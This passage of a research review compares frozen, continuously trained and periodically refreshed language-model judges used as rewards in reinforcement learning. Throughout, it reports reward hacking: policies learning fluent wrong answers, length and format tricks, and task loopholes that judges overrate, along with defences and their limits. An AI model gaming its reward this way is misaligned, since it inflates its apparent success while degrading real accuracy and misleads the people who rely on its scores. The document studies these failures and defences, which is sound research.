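The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy found all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge still gave the answer a score of 0.82. Of 220 such answers Wang examined, 127 had the wrong solution plan and 54 had an arithmetic slip. The answers that fooled the judges were generally no longer than the wrong answers the judges rejected.

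No pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any check. As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true labels as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges' rewards had held it back. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even with true labels, so the judges may not explain its failure to improve. They do seem to have contributed to its collapse, since its accuracy was 32% after 150 steps with true labels, but 9% and 2% with the two weakest judges.

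Wang also tested whether exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The 0.5B policy and its 3B Qwen judge were further apart, in both size and measured skill, than the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge. Yet the 0.5B policy reached the 0.3 threshold 2.6 times sooner. Keeping a judge ahead of the policy may therefore not be enough if the judge has exploitable errors from the start. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of the ability gap.

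The measured speed of exploitation also depends on the threshold. Wang originally specified 0.5 and added the 0.3 version later, because the 7B Qwen judge levelled off just below 0.5. The average time to reach the 0.5 threshold ranges from 19 to about 190 steps, and three of the four runs pairing the 0.5B policy with that judge never reached it.

The study covers one task and one judge prompt, with two to four runs per pairing. Both policies were small and weak at the task, and the judges had to answer without written reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, performed the computations and wrote the manuscript under the direction of Wang, the only author, who checked the results. The results are good evidence that small prompted judges can fail quickly, but they don't predict how many steps a larger system would take to fail.

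Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* adds evidence about whether one policy's tricks work on other judges. In each of two iterations, a 4B Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to favor the accepted ones. The starting model judged the first iteration. Zhou describes a single model that writes, judges and learns, which implies that the updated model judged the second, but doesn't specify which weights were used. The main result, that acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat, is therefore not a clean test of a frozen judge.

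Zhou's tests with other models come closer. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy on a Llama judge's verdicts, the share of answers accepted was still 40 percentage points above the share that were correct. Zhou also showed answers from the original self-judged training to judges that had played no part in it. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it. The share rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a 14B Qwen judge. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

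When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Zhou argues that all these judges score how plausible an answer looks, so they all accept a wrong answer if it looks plausible enough.

The gap between judged and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach about 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. If a policy is already right 84% of the time, the gap can't exceed 16 points. This supports freezing the judge on easy tasks, but a policy has most to learn on tasks it usually gets wrong. Even there, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the self-judged training with a 12B Gemma model, so one run without it is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

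Neither Wang nor Zhou compared a frozen judge with an updated one under the same conditions. Their results show that a frozen judge can provide a poor reward, but not that updating it would have prevented the damage.

### Defences that keep the judge frozen

A defender of freezing can answer that these judges were too weak. Wang's results partly support this, since the 0.5B policy kept its accuracy under the 7B Qwen judge. But late in training, that judge accepted 47% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and 54% of the 1.5B policy's.

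Changing how the judge works had a much larger effect in Zhou's study. A judge told to solve the problem before scoring still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2% of the same wrong answers. Zhou also trained the Gemma policy on the verdicts of a separate 4B Qwen model that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Though a third of the policy's size, this judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers in all three runs.

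The method requires a final answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and advice. The judge must also be able to solve the task, because it will reject a correct answer to any problem it gets wrong. In a programming test without training, where judges picked the best of 16 programs, committing to a solution first made a 1.7B judge slightly worse and an 8B judge better. A frozen judge of this kind is hard to exploit, but its ability to evaluate answers has a firm limit, which may also have stopped the frozen version of J-Zero after three rounds.

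Another reply is to limit how far the policy can move. A *KL penalty* lowers the reward as the policy's answers become less probable under a reference model, usually the starting model. Wang didn't use one, and neither did *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tried to predict which flaws in a judge a policy will exploit. When Wang's 0.5B policy reached the 0.3 threshold with the 3B Qwen judge, it had moved 5.0–7.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from its starting point. A penalty strong enough to keep it closer might have delayed the exploitation, but Wang didn't test this. Zhou's DPO training did discourage movement away from the starting model, but the policy still exploited the judge.

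In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) say that the KL penalty slows learning, and they propose a replacement. They also cite Gao and colleagues to support the claim that the penalty may not improve performance. In one test, they trained a 0.5B policy on GSM8K with a 1.5B judge. The policy exploited the judge and its true reward collapsed, but the collapse did not occur when they used their method.

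The method, gradient regularisation, penalises large gradients to steer the policy towards regions where a small change in its weights barely changes the score. The theory is that a judge's mistakes often form narrow peaks, as when it gives a high score to a wrong answer only in one particular format. The method beat a KL penalty across the paper's experiments, but the paper doesn't show that it keeps a policy away from broad regions of error. A judge that accepts almost any fluent wrong solution might have such a region.

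Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the KL penalty's reference model during training led to flatter regions where the reward was more accurate. This method refreshes the reference model while the judge stays frozen.

Early stopping could have avoided the worst outcomes in Wang's study, but there was little improvement to preserve. With the 1.5B Qwen judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy peaked at step 20, 1.5 points above its starting level, and had fallen to 9% by step 150. A developer could not have used the judge's score to decide when to stop, because it kept rising. Accuracy on the training answers was also misleading. In the pairings Wang checked, it rose early mainly because the policy's random samples moved closer to the answers the policy was already most likely to give.

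Stopping at the right time therefore requires an outside signal, such as a small set of labelled problems or a test that no honest answer can pass. A test of the second kind exposed cheating agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, where exploited runs had perfect reported scores on a set of contract-analysis tasks and a clean run scored 68.1%.

A short trial run may also end before the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the judge. To check its method, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a judge built to accept any answer without a box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this flaw only at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. In another run, the policy was not seeded towards the flaw, produced only 5 unboxed answers out of 76,800, and never exploited the flaw.

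The last common reply is to show the judge the correct answer so that it doesn't have to guess from plausibility. This wasn't enough for Ackermann and colleagues, whose 1.5B judge had the true answer in every case. Rewarding exact matches directly did avoid the inflation in Zhou's study, but a judge is hardly necessary for tasks that allow this.

Even the frozen judge in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, which scores each output against a known input, had a loophole. When asked which ingredients make a given product, the policy could score well by repeating the product, since the judge could then recover it easily. The paper closes the loophole with a program that checks whether the output is a valid set of separate chemicals. The judge's weights stayed the same, but someone had to notice the flaw and write the check. With it, the policy's answers matched the recorded ingredients 32.3%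 of the time, compared with 15.7% without it.

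## The case for training the judge continuously

A judge that trains alongside the policy might learn to penalize exploits such as the chemistry loophole without a person having to notice them first. It would also be less likely to go stale, because it trains on the policy's current answers.

Fast correction matters because exploitation compounds. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers use a trick the judge overrates, and each policy step doubles the odds of the trick. With a frozen judge, or one due for its first refresh after ten steps, about 91% of answers use the trick by step 10. If the judge instead updates after every policy step, and each update halves the trick's unfair advantage, the odds grow by a factor of 2, then 1.5, then 1.25 and so on, and the share levels off at about 4.6%.

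This example assumes that the judge's training data includes the trick while it is still rare, and that the labels correctly mark it as bad. Without correct labels, the updates could cause judge drift instead.

### A judge updated at every step

In each training step, *Cooper* updates the policy once and then the judge once. The judge is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that scores each answer from 0 to 1, given the question and a reference answer. The policy generates 16 answers per question and learns from the judge's scores through GRPO.

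To build each training pair for the judge, the algorithm uses Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers with the reference, to find a correct answer among the policy's 16 answers. An assistant model then rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and Math-Verify confirms that the result is wrong. If the algorithm can't build a valid pair, it skips the question.

The wrong answers are artificial because Math-Verify is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. On a labelled test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected. Training on its rejections would therefore teach the judge to mark down many correct answers. The drawback is that the judge never trains on the policy's own wrong answers, so any correction of an exploit is indirect.

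The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small policies.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Judge updated every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper's printed averages for Qwen, 38.9% for the frozen judge and 54.9% for the starting model, don't match those scores. Accuracy collapsed under the frozen judge by either set of averages.

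The Qwen policy's accuracy began to collapse around step 120, when the average score given by the frozen judge jumped to nearly 1. The average score given by the updated judge stayed around 0.5. Yet the two judges were almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled answers: the frozen judge was 89.4% accurate, and the updated one stayed near 89.7% throughout training. No one could have predicted from these accuracies that the policy would exploit one judge and not the other. The updated judge's steady accuracy also suggests that it did not drift, at least on the kinds of answers in that test.

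This is strong evidence against leaving that judge frozen, but it doesn't show that the judge needed an update at every step. Only the updated judge received new labelled pairs throughout training. A judge retrained on the same pairs every 50 steps might also have avoided the collapse, but the paper doesn't test one. Math-Verify alone came within about half a percentage point of the full system for both policies, so most of the benefit was available without a model judge.

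### One judge update for every three policy updates

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a 7B policy to solve mathematics problems and a 7B judge to check each step of its solutions. The judge first trains alone for 40 steps, then receives one update after every three policy updates. This is technically a periodic refresh, but the interval is so short that the judge is co-trained almost continuously.

The policy earns 1 point if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The judge adds a smaller reward for each step. In a solution with ten steps, a step is worth +0.1 if the judge rates it correct and −0.1 if not. The algorithm calculates advantages from the two rewards separately and then combines them. With GRPO, the judge's part starts with a weight of 0.1, which decays to 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training. Each token's advantage adds up the scores of the current and later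 steps, so the starting weight may understate the judge's influence.

The judge also learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward when its overall verdict matches the result of a check against the known answer, plus a bonus for following the required format. It never receives labels for individual steps.

Training the judge on the policy's latest solutions at first made it reject everything, because most early solutions were wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a judge that rejects them all is right 90% of the time. *RL Tango* fixes this by giving more weight to whichever solutions are rarer, right or wrong. When 90% are wrong, each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one.

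After 200 policy steps, the policy averaged 46.1% on five competition-level mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using only the known answers. This comparison shows that the trained judge's feedback helped, but it doesn't show that updating the judge frequently did.

*RL Tango* includes a smaller experiment with 1.5B models, which had to join the last letters of the words in a list. With a frozen judge, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps. It improved as the weight given to the judge decayed, but still finished behind the baseline. The policy did best when the judge was trained alongside it.

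The frozen judge in this experiment was inaccurate from the start because its earlier training mainly taught it the output format. A fairer comparison would use a judge that was trained well before it was frozen, like the one Teng and colleagues used.

The same experiment offers some direct support for training on fresh answers. The judge soon stopped improving when it trained against a frozen policy, but kept improving when both trained. However, the test solutions came from each run's own policy, so the judges were tested on different solutions. Even the frozen judge's score shifted slightly as its policy changed.

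### One model in both roles

One set of weights can serve as both policy and judge, which saves the memory a second model would need. Every policy update then also changes the judge.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to train a 7B model that reads text and images. A program checks each answer against the known one. The result serves as the policy's reward and also labels the answer for three further exercises, in which the model decides whether an answer is right, picks the better of two, or corrects a wrong one. The model averaged 58.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.2% for a policy-only GRPO version, and 54.1% on judging benchmarks, compared with 50.0%.

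In *SPARK*, the policy's training reward comes from the program, not the model's own judging, despite the word "co-evolving" in the paper's full title. The model uses its own verdicts at test time, when it reviews its answer and tries again if it decides the answer is wrong. The results therefore suggest that practice at judging can help a model solve problems, but Liu and colleagues don't test whether a changing judge provides a good reward.

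Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs in *JudgeRLVR* that the two roles can also interfere with each other. They trained a 30B model first to judge mathematics solutions and then to write them, with known answers providing the reward in both stages. In a second version, they replaced the first stage with an equal mix of judging and solving. The two versions did about equally well on mathematics, averaging 79.8% and 79.7%. But on five benchmarks outside mathematics, the mixed version averaged 75.0% and the judge-first version 78.1%. The mixed version's outputs were also longer there, averaging 12,400 tokens instead of 9,100.

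Duo and colleagues suggest that the two objectives produced conflicting updates to the shared weights. Less practice at judging could also explain the difference, without any interference, because the mixed version spent only half of its first stage on judging. Outside mathematics, a model that never practised judging averaged 73.7%, and one that practised only judging averaged 77.8%. As in *SPARK*, the policy's reward did not come from the judge.

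### A standard that moves with the policy

Rescoring saved answers can show that a continuously updated judge has become more lenient, but a developer needs an outside signal to tell whether the new standard is better than the old one.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with no outside signal. The model, an 8B Qwen3, writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, which gives 24 verdicts. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Each verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if the two answers tie. A single update trains the model on both the answers and the verdicts, so the policy and the judge change together at every step.

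The reward for verdicts measures consistency, and a bad judge can be consistent. Suppose the four answers always appear in the same order and the judge always picks the second of the two it reads. Answer 4 wins all its comparisons, answer 3 loses only to answer 4, and so on. All 24 verdicts agree with the resulting ranking, so the judge earns the full reward without considering what the answers say.

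Ou and colleagues prevent this by swapping the order in half of the comparisons. The same judge would then split every pair evenly, all four answers would tie, and every verdict would earn 0. When they removed the swapping, they measured the continuously updated judge drifting toward a preference for the second answer.

Swapping the order of the answers cannot stop a judge from favouring some feature of them. A judge that always prefers the answer with more headings gives the same verdict in either order, and the policy would learn to add headings. During training, the average reward for verdicts rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which Ou and colleagues describe as 80% accuracy in "global consistency". That figure measures agreement with the model's own ranking, so it doesn't show that 80% of the verdicts were right.

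The summaries also grew too long. Their average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, but stayed around 600 with a rule that counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and favours shorter winners. The starting model may already have preferred long answers, in which case a frozen judge would have had the same weakness.

With both safeguards, the trained model improved according to other judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers to general questions, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. GPT-4o also preferred its summaries and stories to the original model's, with win rates of about 62%, counting ties as half. Training lasted only a few dozen steps, and the evaluators were language models, which may share some of the judge's preferences.

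In one ablation, Ou and colleagues removed the reward for verdicts, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 54.5%. The judge still used the policy's current weights, so it kept changing at every step. The result shows the value of training the model to judge, but because they did not test a frozen judge, it does not show whether keeping the judge current helps.

Two of their baselines allow a closer comparison of schedules. In both, the policy judges its own answers and learns through DPO, with no separate training in judging. Self-Rewarding works in rounds, while Online-DPO generates and judges new answers at every step. Online-DPO scored 54.1% on AlpacaEval, and Self-Rewarding never exceeded 51.3% in three rounds. Online-DPO also did better than Self-Rewarding when each was compared with the SERL model on summaries and stories. These results favour continuous updating, but Online-DPO trains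 on fresher answers as well as using a fresher judge, and it compares answers in pairs, whereas Self-Rewarding scores each one separately.

#### A self-judging model with a frozen judge

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports runs that look like a continuously updated judge becoming too lenient. A 7B Qwen model learned to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and the same kind of model judged its answers. With three of the four judging prompts, the judge's scores eventually rose above those of a program that checked the arithmetic, and the judge rejected far fewer wrong answers. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as it did when the program scored the answers.

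The judge in these runs was a fixed copy of the starting model, so the gap between its scores and the program's arose because the model in training exploited the judge, not because the judge drifted.

In another experiment, the model generated and judged its own practice problems in calculus, and its score on problems from a university integration contest levelled off at 43%. Simonds and colleagues think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau, and they propose updating both models as future work. However, a frozen judge does not always limit the policy to the judge's own score. GPT-4o scored 42% on the contest, but when it judged a policy that started at 50%, the policy reached 67% and was still improving when training ended.

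### What the judges learned from

The table classifies the main systems by how they actually update the judge.

| System | Judge's schedule | What the judge learns from | Source of the policy's reward | Comparison with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooper* | One update per policy update | Pairs checked against known answers | Judge | Yes, and the frozen run collapsed |
| *RL Tango* | One update per three policy updates | Known answers | Known answers and judge | Only on the letter task |
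| Liu and colleagues | Shares the policy's weights | Known answers | Known answers | Not relevant, as the judge gives no training reward |
| Ou and colleagues | Shares the policy's weights | Its own overall rankings | Judge | No |
| Simonds and colleagues | Frozen | Nothing during training | Judge | Every run used a frozen judge |

The two systems tested with both a changing judge and a frozen one relied on known answers. In *Cooper*, those answers allowed each update to lower the score of a wrong solution instead of reinforcing the judge's mistakes. Neither result shows that continuous updating is safe without known answers. SERL worked without them, but only over a short run and with safeguards against two biases that Ou and colleagues already knew about. The best evidence for continuous updating therefore comes from mathematics problems with known answers, where developers least need a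 model judge.

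## The case for refreshing the judge between rounds

For essays and advice, people often have to supply the new labels. They can't grade answers after every gradient step, but they can grade a batch every week or so, which suits a judge that is refreshed between rounds.

Between refreshes, the policy optimises one fixed reward, as it would with a frozen judge. At each refresh, the judge catches up with the answers the policy now writes, and its new training pairs can correct exploits the policy has found. In outline, the schedule is:

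```
repeat until training ends:
    repeat k times:                 # the judge stays fixed
        the policy writes answers
        the judge scores them
        the policy takes one training step
    collect new pairs of answers from the policy
    label the better answer in each pair
    train a new judge on the labelled pairs
    replace the old judge with the new one
```

Here k is the refresh interval in policy steps. With a target network, a single copy of the live weights would replace the last four lines. The pause between intervals also lets developers test the new judge, for example against human labels, before the policy trains on its scores.

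Waiting to refresh the judge can make an exploit easier to correct. If 1% of answers use the exploit, a sample of 200 contains about two examples. If half use it by the end of the interval, the sample contains about 100, which gives the new judge far more to learn from. But by then the policy has learned the exploit thoroughly, and further training has to undo it.

### Fresh human labels every week

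Developers adopted this schedule to deal with staleness, without needing the comparison with target networks. Chaudhari and colleagues call it iterated RLHF and list Stiennon and colleagues (2020) as an early example. The best-documented early case is from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks.

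Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. They trained a reward model on these choices, trained a policy on its scores, and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. Each round, they added the new choices to the existing data and trained a new reward model and policy instead of continuing to train the old ones. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they also gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

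Bai and colleagues found that reward models become less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on the first model's scores. The two models gave the policy similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model scored it higher than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws in the first. They attributed the unreliability to a shortage of very good answers in the data. A better policy could supply such answers.

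Better answers were still harder to judge, even with the fresh data. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the earliest model's answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from the weekly-updated policies.

Crowdworkers preferred the weekly-updated models to earlier ones, but the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's answers. They trained the other's on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between those early answers, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the weekly-updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the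 mixed data.

This is good evidence that a judge benefits from training on better answers, even when the amount of data stays the same. But each policy trained on the scores of a single reward model, so this doesn't test replacing a judge partway through training. Bai and colleagues also thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which could have made the later labels better.

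### Four iterations with a simulated human

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, which makes it hard to compare many versions of iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its labels as the truth. The judges were much smaller, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

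In each of four iterations, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new judge on those choices, then trained a policy on the judge's scores for 6,000 PPO steps. They used 8 random seeds for every configuration except one, which had 4, and evaluated the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

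They varied how much each iteration inherits from the earlier ones.

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new judge | Latest comparisons only, a fixed-size sample from all iterations, or everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best |
| Source of the reward | Latest judge, the mean or minimum score from all judges so far, or one judge with their averaged weights | Little difference with 70M judges, but the mean and minimum gained most from larger judges |
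| Policy's starting point | Original model, latest policy, or a blend of the latest policy's weights with those it started from | The original model was the most reliable |

In the first iteration, without a refresh, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth iteration, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores at similar distances under all three ways of choosing the judge's data. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

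By then, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the first one. Wolf and colleagues connect its success to the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that more training data reduces overoptimisation. But data volume can't be the whole explanation, because a judge trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first judge and still prevented the collapse. In a controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, fresher answers also improved a judge without adding data.

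With pooling, each new judge takes longer to train than the last. Training on a fixed-size sample avoids this, but it did only slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone. Combining old judges instead of old data didn't match pooling when the judges had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, using the mean or minimum of their scores came close by the fourth iteration, but training the policy was slower because several judges had to score every answer.

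The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed over the iterations, but most methods improved little after the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Average scores also showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, they found that the mismatch grew again in every iteration as the policy moved far from its starting point.

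#### Carrying a policy from one judge to the next

The best configuration restarted the policy from the original model in every iteration, so each policy trained against a single judge throughout its run. Only the preference data carried over between iterations. The results therefore show that iteration produces a better judge, but not that one continuous training run benefits from switching judges partway through.

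Some runs continued with the latest policy, which is closer to how a Q-learner trains through successive refreshes of its target network, and these runs did worst. Their policies exploited the judge again in the second iteration and never recovered, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the long training, which had made the policies' answers less varied. Blending the weights gave steadier improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

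A new judge may therefore come too late to help a policy that has already gone badly wrong. These runs were a harsh test, however, because each judge trained on only a sample of the pooled comparisons and 6,000 steps gave the policy a long time to exploit small judges. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping each iteration early if the next one will start from its policy.

#### Why repeated refreshes need not settle

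Each refresh changes the policy's reward, which changes the answers the next judge learns from. Wolf and colleagues describe a judge at which this process would stop as *performatively stable*. If developers train a policy on that judge's scores and then retrain the judge on the resulting answers, they get the same judge back.

Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 1 point, and each refresh multiplies that error by a factor r. If r is 0.5, the error falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and shrinks toward zero. But if the first judge makes the policy write such long answers that the next judge learns mainly to penalize length, r is negative. If r is −1.2, the error goes from 1 to −1.2 and then to 1.44. The judges alternate between overrating long answers and overrating short ones, and the error grows, as the weight did in the first one-weight learner.

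Convergence is mathematically guaranteed if the judge's loss function is well behaved and small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the second condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. Pooling might reduce the swings in this example, because the new judge would still train on comparisons from before the policy's answers became too long, but the guarantee doesn't cover pooling either.

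### When the policy becomes the next judge

A refresh can also work without new labels if the latest policy becomes the judge. This is the closest match to a hard update, because the judge's new weights are a copy of the learner's. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a 70B Llama 2 model this way in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

Fine-tuning the model on human-written answers and examples of judging first produced a model called M1. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair, and DPO training on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers, and training on 6,942 pairs of these produced M3.

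Yuan and colleagues describe the reward model as "continually updating", but in each round one fixed model produced all the scores before training on them began. M1 judged the first round and M2 the second, while M3 judged no training answers. The main experiment therefore includes only one refresh of the judge.

The models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The models also became slightly better judges. Their agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%, although neither round included new examples of judging. The original human-based examples had a much larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to M1's 78.7%.

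Yuan and colleagues did not run a version in which M1 judged both rounds, so the gains can't be credited to the refresh. The average answer also more than doubled in length from M1 to M3, and they note that longer answers tend to receive higher quality ratings. A human evaluation on 50 instructions supported the improvement, but the evaluators were the paper's authors.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Self-Rewarding neglects the judge's skill, and a judge that stops improving leads to saturated feedback and reward hacking. The survey describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model on its judgements as well as its answers in each round. But the model also grades those judgements, so the method still has no outside signal.

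#### A refresh that amplifies bad labels

Without an outside signal, a refresh can do more harm than leaving the judge alone. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this with an 8B Llama model that judged its own answers to safety-related questions. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts. When nobody tampered with the self-judging, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three iterations, and the model's agreement with GPT-5's verdicts rose from 84.8% to 91.1%.

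Zhu and colleagues then reversed 15% of the model's correct verdicts, which lowered the initial agreement with GPT-5 to 72.1%. After the first update on these corrupted labels, they either let the updated model continue as judge or froze the judge. By the third iteration, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points with the self-updating judge, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen one. When they reversed 80%, it fell by a further 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively.

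The self-updating judge shared the policy's weights, so the bad labels made the judge drift too. This is direct evidence that freezing can beat refreshing, although the damage was deliberate and the comparison covers one model and one task. Zhu and colleagues also found that when they reversed only 5% of the correct verdicts, a small gain of 0.3 points remained after three iterations, so self-judging could tolerate a few extra mistakes.

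### J-Zero and labels that don't come from the judge

J-Zero needs no new human labels and doesn't train its judge on the judge's own verdicts. The Challenger learns to write tasks on which the Solver scores poorly, with a penalty for repetition. Chu and colleagues then keep the tasks where the Solver's answers vary most in score, because those offer the most to learn from. After the Solver has trained on them, the judge trains for 8 steps, starting from its previous weights.

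The judge learns from two kinds of pairs in equal numbers. In a *role pair*, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task. The Solver's answer counts as better because the Solver has trained to answer tasks well, while the Challenger has only trained to make them hard.

In a *subtask pair*, the Challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is treated as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt. For a request to plan a family's week in Paris, the subtasks covered transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and itinerary layout. Role pairs include answers worse than the Solver's usual ones, while subtask pairs are meant to show the judge better ones, so that it can recognise improvements before the Solver makes them.

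#### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues checked the labels by using another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose the better answer in every pair. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded ties. In the first iteration, Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the role labels but only 21.1% of the subtask labels. The judge trained on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of its labels were right by this measure, little better than chance.

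The subtask labels stayed below 50% for the first three iterations, because splitting a task helps only if the Solver can handle the parts. They passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70–80%. Meanwhile, agreement with the role labels fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues explain that the tasks had become so hard that both the Solver and the Challenger struggled, which made their answers more alike. By these figures, roughly 70% of the later labels were correct.

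The poor early labels don't seem to have damaged the judge. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, its average accuracy rose in every iteration, from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on hard pairs, where the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. Accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. This suggests that the judge didn't simply learn to reward polished or elaborate answers, which would have been a plausible side effect of training it to prefer combined answers.

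#### The comparison with a frozen judge

The table shows average benchmark scores for a 4B Qwen3 policy. The verifiable tasks have answers or instructions that a grader can check, and the unverifiable ones include creative writing and general requests.

| Version | Verifiable | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen 8B judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Refreshed 8B judge, role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
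| Refreshed 8B judge, subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Refreshed 8B judge, both kinds of pairs | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| Frozen 3B judge | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| Refreshed 3B judge, both kinds of pairs | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Freezing the 8B judge lowered performance by 1.66 points on verifiable tasks and 4.44 on unverifiable ones. Training with the frozen judge still produced about 82% of the full system's improvement on verifiable tasks and 60% on unverifiable ones. Refreshing the judge therefore helped more on tasks where the outcome depends on judgement, but much of the improvement occurred without it.

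The 3B judge also did better with refreshes on both sets of tasks, which gives the result some support. Puzzlingly, though, the smaller frozen judge beat the larger frozen one by 3.21 points on unverifiable tasks, more than the 2.75 points that refreshing added to the smaller judge. Chu and colleagues give one score for each version and no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to say how much of any gap is due to chance.

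Chu and colleagues attribute the frozen version's plateau after three iterations to an evaluation ceiling, but an improvement in the refreshed judge's training data would explain the timing equally well. The subtask labels became mostly correct in the fourth iteration, which may be why the refreshed judge pulled ahead then. Both effects could have contributed.

J-Zero improved through ten iterations, while two earlier self-play systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked after two. Chu and colleagues stopped each method once its average score on either set of tasks began to fall, and reported the last version before the fall. Under this rule, neither average can fall before the reported version, so the number of iterations is more informative than the steady rise. Choosing the version by its benchmark scores may also make every method look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

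The gains also varied between policies. An 8B Qwen3 policy improved by 7.88 points on verifiable tasks and 10.18 on unverifiable ones, but a 3B Llama policy gained only 1.89 and 0.35. J-Zero collects no outside data during training, but its judge starts as an existing reward model trained on preference data, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge could reach this level from the constructed pairs alone.

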